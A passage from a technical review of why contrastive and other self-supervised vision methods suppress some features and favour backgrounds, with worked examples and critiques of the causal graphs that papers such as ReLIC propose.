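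So few bits suffice because a short code can distinguish most images in a batch. In a batch of 1,024 images, a 10-bit code has 1,024 possible values, so an anchor shares its code with about one other image on average. A 15-bit code has 32,768 possible values, and about 97% of anchors share theirs with no other image. An encoder that reads only the code can then find nearly every positive, and learning about the picture would hardly lower the loss further. Each additional bit halves the average number of other images that share an anchor's code, so the batch has to double to restore it. Chen, Luo and Li estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, which is more than most datasets contain.

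Size can have a similar effect to a code. They placed two digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide, kept one at 20 pixels and enlarged the other. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on the small digit, in per cent:

| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| 50 pixels | 87.5 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
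| 60 pixels | 24.9 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| 80 pixels | 20.3 | 39.9 | 99.0 |

An untrained network scores about 16.5% on the small digit, so at the higher temperature SimCLR ended up with almost no information about it. Its accuracy on the large digit stayed near 99%. With eight digits of equal size on the canvas, SimCLR still reached 98.9%, so crowding alone does not explain the failure on the small digit. The lower temperature delays the collapse, as expected from Robinson and colleagues' account of hard negatives, but does not prevent it.

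Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that these constructed images are not fully realistic. Real photographs rarely contain a clean binary code, but a scanner mark, a watermark or a typical colour distribution can still supply a few bits that remain in both views.

### Solutions that are nearly as good

Training may never learn a neglected feature, even if learning it would reduce the loss a little further. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) offers a reason. The best encoder with a small output dimension has to discard some information. Padding each of its output vectors with zeros produces an encoder with a larger output dimension. The padding changes no inner product between vectors, so the loss stays the same. Its gradient also stays at zero. The padded encoder is therefore a stationary point in the larger space, where gradient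 descent has no direction to follow, even though it captures no more information than the small encoder did.

The lowest achievable loss also changes very little once the dimension exceeds about 200. An encoder at such a point could therefore have a nearly optimal loss even though the features it has learned are far from optimal.

Li and colleagues describe these points as local minima that are hard to escape, but their proof shows only that each one is either a local minimum or a saddle point, from which some directions lead down. In one example, four images have positive pairs that already match perfectly, each image has one view of each of the other three as negatives, and the temperature is 0.5. When the four vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, they form a square and the loss is 0.25. Adding a zero as a third coordinate places the square on the equator of a sphere. Raising one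 pair of opposite corners and lowering the other pair now reduces the loss immediately, and it keeps falling to 0.19, when the four points form a tetrahedron. The square is therefore a saddle point, and a slight disturbance is enough to escape it.

Their experiments are better evidence that encoders get stuck. They used Colorful-Moving-MNIST, a dataset by Tian and colleagues that places digits on unrelated photographs. A linear classifier on SimCLR's features identified the digit 14.9% of the time and the background object 47.3% of the time. A network trained on both labels reached 93.0% for the digit and 54.5% for the background object. Raising SimCLR's feature dimension to 512 or 1,024 increased digit accuracy only to about 16%.

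Li and colleagues then trained an encoder on the contrastive loss together with a task of filling in missing parts of the image. Digit accuracy was 24.9% when they used both losses from the start, and 88.3% when they first trained on the filling-in task alone for 30 passes over the data. The combined loss was the same in both cases, so the result depended on the encoder's state when contrastive training began.

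Suppression is milder when features overlap. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, SimCLR's features gave 43.9% accuracy on age, 78.1% on gender and 61.7% on ethnicity. A network trained only on ethnicity labels did nearly as well on age (42.1%) and gender (76.8%). A network trained on all three labels reached 54.8% on age, 91.9% on gender and 68.8% on ethnicity.

### Augmentations that link images through the background

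The mechanisms so far don't explain why a model would learn the background rather than the bird when either could identify an image. One possible reason is that augmentations preserve the background better. A crop may cut off a bird's beak or miss the bird entirely and still show plenty of water. Hamidieh and colleagues formalise this idea with a graph that joins two views whenever augmentation can produce both from one image.

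Suppose a dataset contains the four combinations of bird and background in equal numbers, so that bird and background are uncorrelated. Given the group that one view of an image appears to belong to, let the other view appear in:

- the same group, with probability 0.60
- a group with the other bird but the same background, with probability 0.25
- a group with the same bird but the other background, with probability 0.10
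- the group in which both differ, with probability 0.05

In the order waterbird on water, waterbird on land, landbird on water, landbird on land, these probabilities form the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.60&0.10&0.25&0.05\\0.10&0.60&0.05&0.25\\0.25&0.05&0.60&0.10\\0.05&0.25&0.10&0.60\end{pmatrix}$$

Hamidieh and colleagues use the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE whose minimum one can calculate. It looks for vectors, one per row of a matrix $F$, whose inner products reproduce $A$ as closely as possible, by minimising $\|A-FF^\top\|^2$. The solution depends on the eigenvectors of $A$, the patterns across the four groups that $A$ only rescales. The scaling factors are the eigenvalues:

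| Pattern | Waterbird, water | Waterbird, land | Landbird, water | Landbird, land | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 1.00 |
| Background | + | − | + | − | 0.70 |
| Bird | + | + | − | − | 0.40 |
| Bird matches background | + | − | − | + | 0.30 |

Multiplying the first row of $A$ by the background pattern gives 0.60 − 0.10 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.70. The bird pattern gives 0.60 + 0.10 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.40. Each of these eigenvalues is the probability that two views agree on the factor minus the probability that they disagree. Views agree on the background 85% of the time and on the bird 70%.

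An encoder with $k$ dimensions minimizes its loss by keeping the $k$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The remaining loss is the sum of the squares of the other eigenvalues. With two dimensions, one goes to the constant pattern, which is the same for every group, leaving room for only one other. Keeping the background leaves a loss of 0.40² + 0.30² = 0.25, while keeping the bird would leave 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58. The encoder therefore keeps the background and gives a waterbird on water the same vector as a landbird on water. No classifier trained on these vectors, however complex, could identify the birds better than by guessing.

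With three dimensions, both patterns fit, but at different scales. The solution multiplies each pattern by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the background coordinate is ±0.42 and the bird coordinate is ±0.32. This difference in scale still matters if the labelled data are biased. If they contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the linear classifier with the widest margin weights each coordinate in proportion to its size. It gives a waterbird on land a score of 0.32² − 0.42² ≈ −0.075, and so classifies it as a landbird.

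Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier can rely on the background even when pretraining uses groups of equal size. The matrix supports this if the encoder has too few dimensions or the labelled data are biased. But if the encoder keeps three patterns and all four groups appear in the labelled data, the bird coordinate separates the birds perfectly. Real encoders have hundreds of dimensions, but photographs vary in far more than two ways, so it is still plausible that features compete for dimensions.

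Their paper uses the letters α and β for opposite cases in different places, which makes its formulas hard to apply directly, but its measurements are clear. For each pair of groups, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features to tell the groups apart, then tested it on augmented images. They took its error rate as a measure of how often augmentation makes the groups indistinguishable. The averages, in per cent, were:

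| Dataset | Class differs, attribute shared | Attribute differs, class shared | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour; gender) | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Colored MNIST (digit; colour) | 31.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| MetaShift (cat or dog; indoors or outdoors) | 16.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 |
| Waterbirds (bird; background) | 25.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 |

The brackets give the class first and then the spurious attribute. In all four datasets, groups that shared the attribute were easier to confuse than groups that shared the class. The gap is small for MetaShift and large for the other three.

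An error rate is only a rough proxy for the probabilities in $A$. Telling a waterbird from a landbird is harder than telling water from land even in an unaugmented photograph, and CLIP's features may favour backgrounds for reasons unrelated to the augmentations. Comparing the errors with those on unaugmented images would show how much the augmentations contribute.

The calculation used groups of equal size, so balancing the groups would not by itself remove the background's advantage. This fits Hamidieh and colleagues' finding that resampling the groups during pretraining did not consistently improve worst-group accuracy.

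### Negatives that share the anchor's foreground

Another argument is that the negatives encourage shortcuts. Contrastive training treats every other image as a negative, including images of the same kind of object. For object classification, these are false negatives. A SimCLR batch with 16,382 negatives, drawn evenly from the 1,000 ImageNet categories, would contain about 16 false negatives for each anchor.

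Qiang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interventional Contrastive Learning with Meta Semantic Regularizer* that false negatives can lead a contrastive model to rely on the background. In their account, a false negative resembles the anchor in its foreground but, because the batch is random, usually not in its background. Pushing it away therefore mainly reduces the similarity between foregrounds. The positive shares both foreground and background with the anchor, so training can still pull it close using the background. Since each anchor has only one positive, nothing offsets the pressure against the foreground.

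Suppose, for example, that an anchor has one positive and three negatives, and that one of the negatives is a false negative showing the same kind of bird in a different place. Similarity is 1 where the feature in use matches and 0 where it doesn't, and the temperature is 0.5. An encoder that uses only the bird gives the false negative the same similarity as the positive, so its loss is 0.82, compared with 0.34 for an encoder that uses only the background.

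The result depends on the assumption that backgrounds match less often than foregrounds. This assumption is reasonable for holiday photographs, where almost every scene is different. It fails for the naturalist's photographs, which contain two kinds of bird and two kinds of background in equal numbers. A random negative is then as likely to share the anchor's background as its bird, so the argument gives neither feature an advantage. With many species and two backgrounds, the bird would have the advantage. As in the closely related count of collisions, the feature with more distinct values identifies an image better.

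False negatives cannot be the whole explanation either. Qiang and colleagues found that backgrounds affected BYOL, which uses no negatives, in much the same way as SimCLR. They present the argument about false negatives as an intuition and did not test it separately, for example by using labels to remove the false negatives.

### Simple features come first

Once an encoder has learned one feature, the training objective may offer little reward for learning another. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026) gives the most complete proof of this effect, but it concerns supervised learning.

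Each input in the model is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, $y=-x_1x_2$, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are equal. Knowing only one of these two numbers doesn't help predict the label, which is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. The third number is the shortcut, and it equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is small. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on fresh examples at every step.

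A new network has small weights and outputs close to zero, so the first steps depend mainly on which simple features correlate with the label. The first two numbers have a correlation of zero with it, and the third has a correlation of $1-2\lambda$, or 0.8 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. The proof divides what follows into stages:

1. In a very short opening stage, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's contribution to the output.
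2. The weight on the shortcut then grows exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule can grow at a similar rate, but they start from a much smaller push, by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.
3. The network soon classifies most examples correctly and confidently by the shortcut. Such examples produce almost no gradient, so the XOR weights nearly stop growing.

If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ increases, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% on those where it disagrees. In the version with a moderately small starting scale, this happens with roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn the XOR rule if there were no shortcut.

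The condition on $\lambda$ means that counterexamples become vanishingly rare. When they stay at a fixed share of the data, the paper has simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron instead of a full proof. In the calculation, the shortcut's weight levels off, and the weight for the XOR rule then grows at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.40 when counterexamples make up 10% of the data and 0.09 when they make up 1%, so the rule emerges more than four times as slowly at 1%. In simulations with 100 dimensions and enough counterexamples, the network learned the rule, but some of its neurons still represented the shortcut.

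A comparable step does not follow automatically for contrastive learning, where the correct answer is an image's identity and the alternatives change with each batch, but there is circumstantial evidence that something similar happens. In Robinson and colleagues' experiments, colour prevailed over other features when the negatives were easy, and a linear classifier could already identify colour well from an untrained network. In the experiments with two digits, an untrained network identified digits 80 pixels wide 29.0% of the time and the small ones 16.5% of the time. In both cases, the feature that prevailed was already easier to identify before training. Zhang and colleagues also list SGD's bias towards simple features among the known causes of suppression in contrastive learning.

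### When the target is pixels or features

Reconstruction changes the incentive because the target is the image itself. An encoder that ignores a digit causes an error in every pixel of that digit, and no amount of information about the background can make up for it. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on Colorful-Moving-MNIST, with linear classifiers on frozen features:

| Pretext task | Digit accuracy (%) | Background accuracy (%) |
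|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (SimCLR) | 14.9 | 47.3 |
| Filling in missing regions | 84.7 | 35.0 |
| Reproducing the whole image (autoencoder) | 81.0 | 32.9 |

Reconstruction preserved the digit but was worse for classifying the background object. In the random-code experiment, Chen, Luo and Li also found that the extra bits hardly affected a variational autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a compressed description.

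As with MAE, reconstruction depended much less on augmentations than SimCLR did in a comparison by Li and colleagues. When they removed every augmentation except cropping, SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.9% to 40.3%, while accuracy after training to reconstruct missing regions fell only from 43.7% to 42.7%. Reconstruction's best result was far below SimCLR's best, but slightly above SimCLR's result without the augmentations that block its shortcuts.

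The encoder has to reproduce pixels; having to predict something is not enough. Li and colleagues also combined contrastive training with a jigsaw task, in which the network puts shuffled patches back in order. Digit accuracy was 16.1%, about the same as without the jigsaw, because the network can find the order from the background alone.

Squared pixel error is also biased, because it weights features by how many pixels they affect and how strongly. A hospital token of 10 by 10 pixels covers 0.2% of a 224 by 224 image. Leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error, although the token alone might be enough to match two views. A background that fills most of the frame accounts for most of the error, so reconstruction strongly favors encoding it. The greater risk is then that the encoder represents the bird in a form a linear classifier cannot easily use, rather than losing it.

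Li and colleagues' figures may not hold for current masked encoders. In their experiments on Colorful-Moving-MNIST, they hid three to five small rectangles, covering at most 31% of the image, and used a six-layer network. MAE hides 75% of the image and uses much larger networks. Englert and Dubbelman's more recent comparison shows a similar trade-off, though, with MAE doing worse on object categories and better on camera rotation.

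Joint-embedding prediction, used in BYOL and in the part of DINOv3 that predicts hidden patches, lies between the two approaches. Its target consists of learned features, which can lose information that fixed pixels would keep. If the predicting network and the target network both ignore the digit, the target does not contain it, so the prediction can omit it without error.

The available tests of BYOL support this reasoning. On Colorful-Moving-MNIST, its features gave 15.5% accuracy on digits and 49.0% on backgrounds, almost the same as SimCLR's. Chen, Luo and Li found in preliminary experiments that random bits also suppress image features in BYOL. Methods without negatives can avoid collapse and still fail in this way. *Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning* also disputes the common belief that avoiding collapse is enough for such methods to learn good features.

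## Causal graphs proposed for self-supervised training

A method needs some explanation of how the background came to affect a representation in order to remove it. Causal methods express this explanation as a graph. Two of the graphs proposed for self-supervised training describe how an image is generated from its contents. Two others describe how the views in a positive pair are related, and these are harder to defend.

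### Content and style as causes of the image

*Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) proposes the simplest graph, for a method called ReLIC. The paper divides the factors behind an image into content, which matters for downstream tasks, and style, which does not. In a task that distinguishes dogs from giraffes, content is the parts of the animals, and style includes the background, lighting and camera lens. Arrows run from both content and style to the image, and from content to the downstream label. No arrow runs from style to the label, and content and style are connected only through the image.

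The graph lets ReLIC treat an augmentation as an intervention on style and penalise an encoder whose predictions change with the augmentation. The graph also implies that object and background are uncorrelated. Half of the naturalist's photographs have water in the background, so under this graph half of the waterbirds should appear in front of water, but 82% do. This check only needs labels for both bird and background, and the training sets of Waterbirds and Colored MNIST would fail it too. Selecting photographs by how they look could still produce a correlation under this graph, because the image is a collider.

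Mitrovic and colleagues treat the independence of content and style as equivalent to the claim that changing style preserves content, but the second claim is weaker. Pasting water behind a landbird does not change the bird, even if birds and backgrounds are strongly correlated. ReLIC's invariance condition requires only that style influence neither the content nor the label, so a correlation between bird and background refutes the graph but does not violate the condition.

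Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, add an arrow from content to style. With content $c$, style $s$, image $x$ and independent noise terms $u_c$ and $u_s$, their equations are

$$c := f_c(u_c), \qquad s := f_s(c, u_s), \qquad x := f(c, s)$$

The background can now depend on the bird to any degree, as it does in Waterbirds. An augmented view is a counterfactual version of the photograph, with the same content and noise but a different rule for style. The proof that an encoder can separate content from style under certain conditions assumes this graph.

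Interventions can refute the new arrow, but correlations between content and style cannot, because equations of this form can produce any joint distribution of the two. The table compares three accounts of the naturalist's photographs, including the original one, in which the site influences both bird and background. The second column of figures is for the case where someone releases waterbirds at sites chosen by coin toss, and the third is for the case where someone pastes water behind every bird.

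| Account | Waterbirds in front of water, as observed | The same, after random release | Share of waterbirds, after pasting water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and background are independent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bird influences background | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| Site influences both | 82% | 50% | 50% |

The second account would be right if waterbirds sought out water wherever they were. The last column is the same for all three accounts, and only that column describes what an augmentation does. A method that relies on augmentation therefore doesn't depend on why bird and background correlate. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem likewise allows any statistical dependence between content and style, so it would still hold if a common cause replaced their arrow between the two.

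*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* introduces Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered objects. They include hares whose colour tends to match the background and the spotlight, as camouflage would. If the hare's colour counts as content and the background as style, then style influences content, which reverses the paper's assumed arrow from content to style. Changing the background of the finished image would still be harmless, because the hare would keep its colour. A crop that misses the hare is a more serious problem, because it changes the content.

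In both graphs, whether the background counts as style depends on the augmentations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues define content as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, and Mitrovic and colleagues note that the choice of augmentations implicitly determines what counts as style. When small crops were the only augmentation on Causal3DIdent, the encoder's features predicted the background's hue perfectly but the object's class only 14% of the time, which is chance level for seven classes. Under von Kügelgen and colleagues' definition, the background's hue was content in that experiment.

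### The anchor as a label

The other two graphs start from the pair of views. View matching pulls the positive toward the anchor much as supervised training pulls a network's output toward a label. Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* that the anchor acts as an implicit label, so each pair is a class and each batch is a separate classification task. They apply the same reasoning to masked autoencoders, where the masked image is the positive and the original is the anchor.

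Treating one view of an image as the label for the other is a fair description of the loss, but it doesn't establish which variable causes which. The two papers led by Qiang both draw a causal arrow between the views, but in opposite directions. ReLIC avoids this problem by using the image's index in the dataset as the label, so both views of image 17 have the label 17.

The 2022 graph by Qiang and colleagues has an arrow from the positive view to the anchor, and arrows to both from a node called semantic information. Because this node includes background features, they call the background a confounder. If the graph is right, the similarity between two views overstates the effect of one on the other, and backdoor adjustment over the semantic features would remove the excess.

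The graph printed in the conference proceedings swapped the semantic node and the positive view, an error Qiang and colleagues later corrected. If the arrows were unchanged, the misprinted graph makes the semantic features an intermediate step between the positive and the anchor, so adjusting for them would remove part of the effect rather than a bias.

The 2022 graph implies nothing about the correlation between object and background, since both belong to the same node. Qiang and colleagues support it with an experiment on 30 categories from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They trained SimCLR and BYOL either on full images or on only the part inside the object's bounding box, and tested each encoder both ways:

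- Encoders trained on full images did better on full images than on boxes.
- Encoders trained on boxes did better on boxes than on full images.
- Training and testing on boxes gave the best results of all.

They call it a paradox that the background helps in one case and hurts in another, and they propose confounding as the explanation. But networks usually do best on images like those they trained on, which explains the first two results without any confounder. The third result has another possible explanation, because cropping a test image to its bounding box also shows the classifier where the object is. The experiment is good evidence that these encoders use the background, but it doesn't support this graph over any other in which the background affects the image.

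The 2025 graph reverses the arrow between the views. The anchor and an unobserved factor $s$, such as colour or background, jointly produce the positive:

$$x^+ = F(s, x^{\text{label}}) + \epsilon$$

Here $x^{\text{label}}$ is the anchor and $\epsilon$ is noise. A dotted line joins $s$ and the anchor because Qiang and colleagues hold that the relation between $s$ and the anchor changes between batches. Their examples are Colored MNIST, where colour depends on the digit's class, and PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where the style may differ from batch to batch. Object and background can correlate to any degree in a given batch, while the mechanism $F$ stays the same. A method can therefore choose batches in which $s$ and the anchor are independent.

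Evidence that $F$ itself differed between batches would count against the graph. The dotted link varies substantially only if batches come from different sources, for example if one contains only sketches and the next only photographs. If the naturalist instead drew batches of 1,000 photographs at random from a large collection with the same proportions, bird and background would match in 82% of photographs on average, and the match rate would fall between 80% and 84% in about 95% of batches.

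Qiang and colleagues also assume that both causes of the positive view can be recovered from it, apart from noise, and infer that $s$ and the anchor are independent given the view. In an appendix, they explain that this is because both variables produce the view. That alone would usually make the variables dependent given the view, because the view is a collider. The independence has to come from recovering both causes from the view, which is impossible when a crop has missed the bird.

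The 2025 graph links every pair of its variables, as do the 2022 graph and von Kügelgen and colleagues' graph. By their structure alone, these three graphs are therefore compatible with any pattern of correlations. ReLIC's graph is the only one that rules some patterns out, and the naturalist's photographs show a pattern that it rules out. Any argument for the other three has to be based on how the images and views were produced.

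### Does one view cause the other?

In SimCLR, a program makes each view from the source photograph, so the arrows run from the source to each view, and none runs between the views. Altering one view leaves the other unchanged, which confirms this. SimCLR's loss also uses each view as the anchor in turn, so an arrow from positive to anchor would have to run in both directions, which these graphs do not allow.

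The missing arrow matters for what an adjustment can achieve, because it means that one view has no effect on the other, for the object as well as for the background. Suppose that both views of each of the naturalist's 1,000 photographs clearly show the bird and the background. If the positive shows water, the anchor shows water with probability 1. Pasting water into every positive leaves the anchors unchanged. Only 500 of them show water, so the probability is 0.5, the same as without looking at the positive. Pasting a waterbird into every positive gives the same result, because only 500 anchors show a waterbird.

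Adjusting for everything the views share would therefore leave an encoder with nothing to learn. The designer presumably wants the encoder to match views using features that distinguish photographs with the same background. That is a sensible goal, and averaging over backgrounds may help to reach it. But the resulting quantity is an association within groups of similar photographs, not the effect of one view on another.

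In a masked autoencoder, the arrow from anchor to positive is correct, because a program produces the masked picture from the original. But the original already contains the background, so once the original and the mask are fixed, no separate background factor can influence the masked picture. A picture also cannot be independent of its own background unless every picture has the same one.

The 2025 graph therefore makes sense only if the anchor node represents something narrower than a picture, such as the object in it. Qiang and colleagues come close to this reading when they restrict the graph to cases where $s$ has no meaning for the task, and in one proof they replace the anchor with a label of +1 or −1. On this reading, object and background jointly produce the view, as content and style do in the two earlier graphs. The only difference is that the 2025 graph does not specify the link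 between them.

### Can a network's filters be a common cause?

In their 2022 paper, Qiang and colleagues also write that the semantic node can be regarded as the encoder's convolution kernels, the small learned filters that the network slides across an image. But retraining the network doesn't change any photograph, so there can't be a causal arrow from the filters to the pixels of a view.

The arrow is defensible if the nodes stand for feature vectors rather than images, since the vectors depend on the filters. But a confounder must vary across cases to produce a correlation, and at any one moment every image in a batch passes through the same filters, so the filters cannot explain why some pairs of vectors are more alike than others. The filters do change during training, partly because of the positives the network has already seen. A graph with separate nodes for each training step could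 represent this, but it would describe how the training run unfolded, not why two views match.

Each filter's response varies in strength between images. These responses are effects of the image, so they are not a common cause of the views either. They could serve as measurements of a common cause, the bird and background in the source photograph. An adjustment that uses them would be only as good as the measurements, and if the encoder has learned little about the bird, its responses will measure the bird poorly.

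Recommender systems provide a clearer example of a confounder. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to rank items, such as songs, for the users of a streaming service. A description of the user affects how the user responds and also correlates with incidental features of the items shown, because an earlier version of the system chose those items for that user. The confounding path therefore runs from the item back through its incidental features to the user, then forward to the response.

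The user differs between records, exists before the recommendation, and has a description in the logs. The service can also change which item it shows, so "the effect of the item" has a clear meaning. Felekis and colleagues must still assume, among other things, that the incidental features do not affect the response once the user and the item's other features are known. Because this is a claim about listeners and songs, experiments could show that it is false.

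### The background as a second cause

In the naturalist's graph, the confounder is the site, and the background is a second cause of the image. One can still adjust for the background to estimate how the bird affects the image. The misleading path runs from the bird back to the site, then to the background and on to the image. Holding either the site or the background fixed blocks this path, and both adjustments give the same answer. Calling the background a confounder is therefore a mistake in terminology that does not affect the estimate.

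In Waterbirds, by contrast, the label determines the scene, so the background lies on the causal path from the label to the image. Adjusting for the background leaves only the label's direct effect, through the bird's own pixels. The designer of a bird classifier may want that direct effect, but backdoor adjustment is supposed to estimate the total effect.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can also create an association where none existed. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in supervised learning in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*. They argue that most causal graphs in the field describe how data are generated, with arrows from features to the image, whereas a network computes its features from the image. In their graph of representation learning, arrows run from the image to an invariant feature, such as a digit's shape, and to a spurious feature,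 such as its colour. Another arrow runs from the invariant feature to the label, and an undirected line joins the spurious feature and the label.

In the causal graph, the line between the spurious feature (colour) and the label has two proposed explanations. The first is that a hidden common cause influences both. The relation between shape and label is then already unconfounded, and adjusting for colour would introduce a bias. The second is that colour and the label both influence the embedding, the vector that the network learns, and training holds the embedding fixed. This creates a misleading path between shape and label, and adjusting for colour closes it.

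Qin and colleagues choose the second explanation because of a test on Colored MNIST. An ordinary classifier was over 95% accurate when colours and labels had the same relation in training and test data. Its accuracy fell sharply when 90% of the training images followed a colour rule and the test images followed none. They reason that if a hidden common cause were responsible, shape and label would be unconfounded and the classifier should have stayed accurate. But their theorem applies to a predictor that uses only shape. An ordinary classifier can also use colour, which predicts the training labels under either explanation, so its accuracy should fall under both.

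Their other evidence is that accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 60.1% to 62.5% when they added their adjustment for the spurious feature to an existing method for balancing batches. The standard deviations across three runs were 1.0 and 2.5 points, so the gain could be noise. The embedding raises the same difficulty as the filters. A trained network computes it from the image alone, so the label can influence it only through earlier training.

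Their warning about adjustment holds whichever explanation is right. Suppose the naturalist takes 1,000 photographs, 250 for each combination of morning or evening and coast or inland. Every bird on the coast is a waterbird and every bird inland is a landbird. The time of day determines the colour of the light, which has nothing to do with the birds. Haze is common on coastal mornings (90%) and rare on inland evenings (10%), and it appears half the time in the other two cases:

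| Light | Haze | Waterbirds | Landbirds | Share of waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Yes | 225 | 125 | 64.3% |
| Morning | No | 25 | 125 | 16.7% |
| Evening | Yes | 125 | 25 | 83.3% |
| Evening | No | 125 | 225 | 35.7% |

Without adjustment, the share of waterbirds is correctly 50% in both kinds of light. Adjusting for haze creates a false difference of 19 points, even though haze looks like something to adjust for because it correlates with both the light and the birds. Half of all the photographs are hazy, so the adjustment gives equal weight to the hazy and clear rows, and the share of waterbirds comes out at 40.5% in morning light and 59.5% in evening light. Adjusting for the site instead gives 50% for both.

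## Augmentation as intervention, and when it separates content from style

Pasting water behind every bird breaks the link between bird and background whichever causal graph is right, but a designer cannot repaint a million unlabelled photographs by hand. Mitrovic and colleagues propose that augmentations can partly replace this repainting. A well-chosen crop, blur or colour shift changes how a picture looks without changing what it shows. ReLIC therefore treats applying an augmentation $a$ as an intervention that sets the style variable $S$ to some value $s_a$, written do(S = $s_a$).

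Augmentations only partly match interventions on style. A colour shift can imitate different lighting, but no standard augmentation changes the background behind a duck from a lake to a field. Mitrovic and colleagues accept that a fixed set of augmentations covers only some of the possible styles.

### What ReLIC adds to the contrastive loss

If content alone determines a label, the label's distribution given the content stays the same under every setting of style. ReLIC uses the image's index in the dataset as the label during pretraining, and trains the encoder so that its predictions of this index do not change with the augmentation.

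Let $a$ stand for a pair of augmentations, one for the image to identify and one for the candidates. Write $p_a(j \mid x_i)$ for candidate $j$'s share of the total InfoNCE weight when image $i$ is the anchor. The loss is then

$$-\sum_i \sum_a \log p_a(i\mid x_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i\sum_{a,b}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_a(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,p_b(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary contrastive loss. The second is a penalty that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\sum_j p(j)\log\frac{p(j)}{q(j)}$, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal. $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty.

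Suppose the anchor shows a duck on a lake, and the two incorrect candidates show a gull on a lake and a duck in a field. Under one pair of augmentations, the encoder gives the correct photograph a probability of 0.80, the gull 0.15 and the other duck 0.05. Under another pair, it gives them 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. The contrastive loss is 0.22 both times, because it depends only on the correct photograph's probability. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.15 ln 3 − 0.05 ln 3 ≈ 0.11, so ReLIC penalises the encoder for relying on the water in one case and on the bird in the other.

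But an encoder that gives the gull 0.15 under every augmentation incurs no penalty from the KL term. The term makes the encoder consistent across augmentations, which removes only the features that some augmentation changes.

### The refinement theorem

Mitrovic and colleagues connect the image's index to later labels through refinement. One labelling refines another if any two images that share a label in the first also share a label in the second. For example, dog and cat breeds refine the labels "dog" and "cat". The index refines every labelling of the dataset, since no two images share an index.

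Their theorem takes a set of downstream tasks $Y_t$ and a proxy task $Y^R$ that refines all of them. If the distribution of $Y^R$ given the representation $f(X)$ is the same under every intervention on style, then so is the distribution of each $Y_t$. The proof averages over the finer labels:

$$p^{do(s)}(Y_t \mid f(X)) = \sum_r p(Y_t \mid Y^R = r)\; p^{do(s)}(Y^R = r \mid f(X))$$

Neither factor on the right depends on the style $s$, so the left side doesn't either. For example, if the encoder assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three photographs of waterbirds whatever the style, it assigns 0.8 to "waterbird" whatever the style.

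The first factor is independent of style only if changing the style does not change the label. This holds when the label is species, because photograph 17 still shows a gull after someone replaces its background, but not when the label is habitat. The second factor is independent of style only if the encoder is consistent under every possible style, but training checks consistency only under the augmentations.

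The theorem also guarantees only that the features are stable, not that they are useful. An encoder that gives every image the same vector satisfies its conditions, so the contrastive term has to make the features informative. Mitrovic and colleagues write that the contrastive term alone does not guarantee generalisation and that training must enforce invariance explicitly. But their theorem gives a sufficient condition, so it cannot show that the invariance penalty is necessary.

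They also argue that the penalty should gather images of one class together. If a crop of one stingray photograph closely resembles a crop of another, and all crops of a photograph must get similar vectors, then the two photographs end up with similar vectors too. But the same argument applies to photographs from different classes, such as a duck and a gull whose crops show the same stretch of water.

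### ReLIC on corrupted images, drawings and Atari games

Mitrovic and colleagues trained encoders on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on two altered collections. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures, origami and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The ImageNet-C figures below give each network's errors as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, an older network. The ImageNet-R figures are plain error rates in per cent.

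| Encoder | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.7 | 63.9 |
| SimCLR | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| ReLIC | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| BYOL | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| ReLIC with BYOL's target network | 70.8 | 76.2 |

On ImageNet-C, ReLIC beats SimCLR by 11.1 points, but it beats BYOL by only 1.5 when both use a target network. That version of ReLIC made fewer errors than BYOL on 13 of the 15 corruptions.

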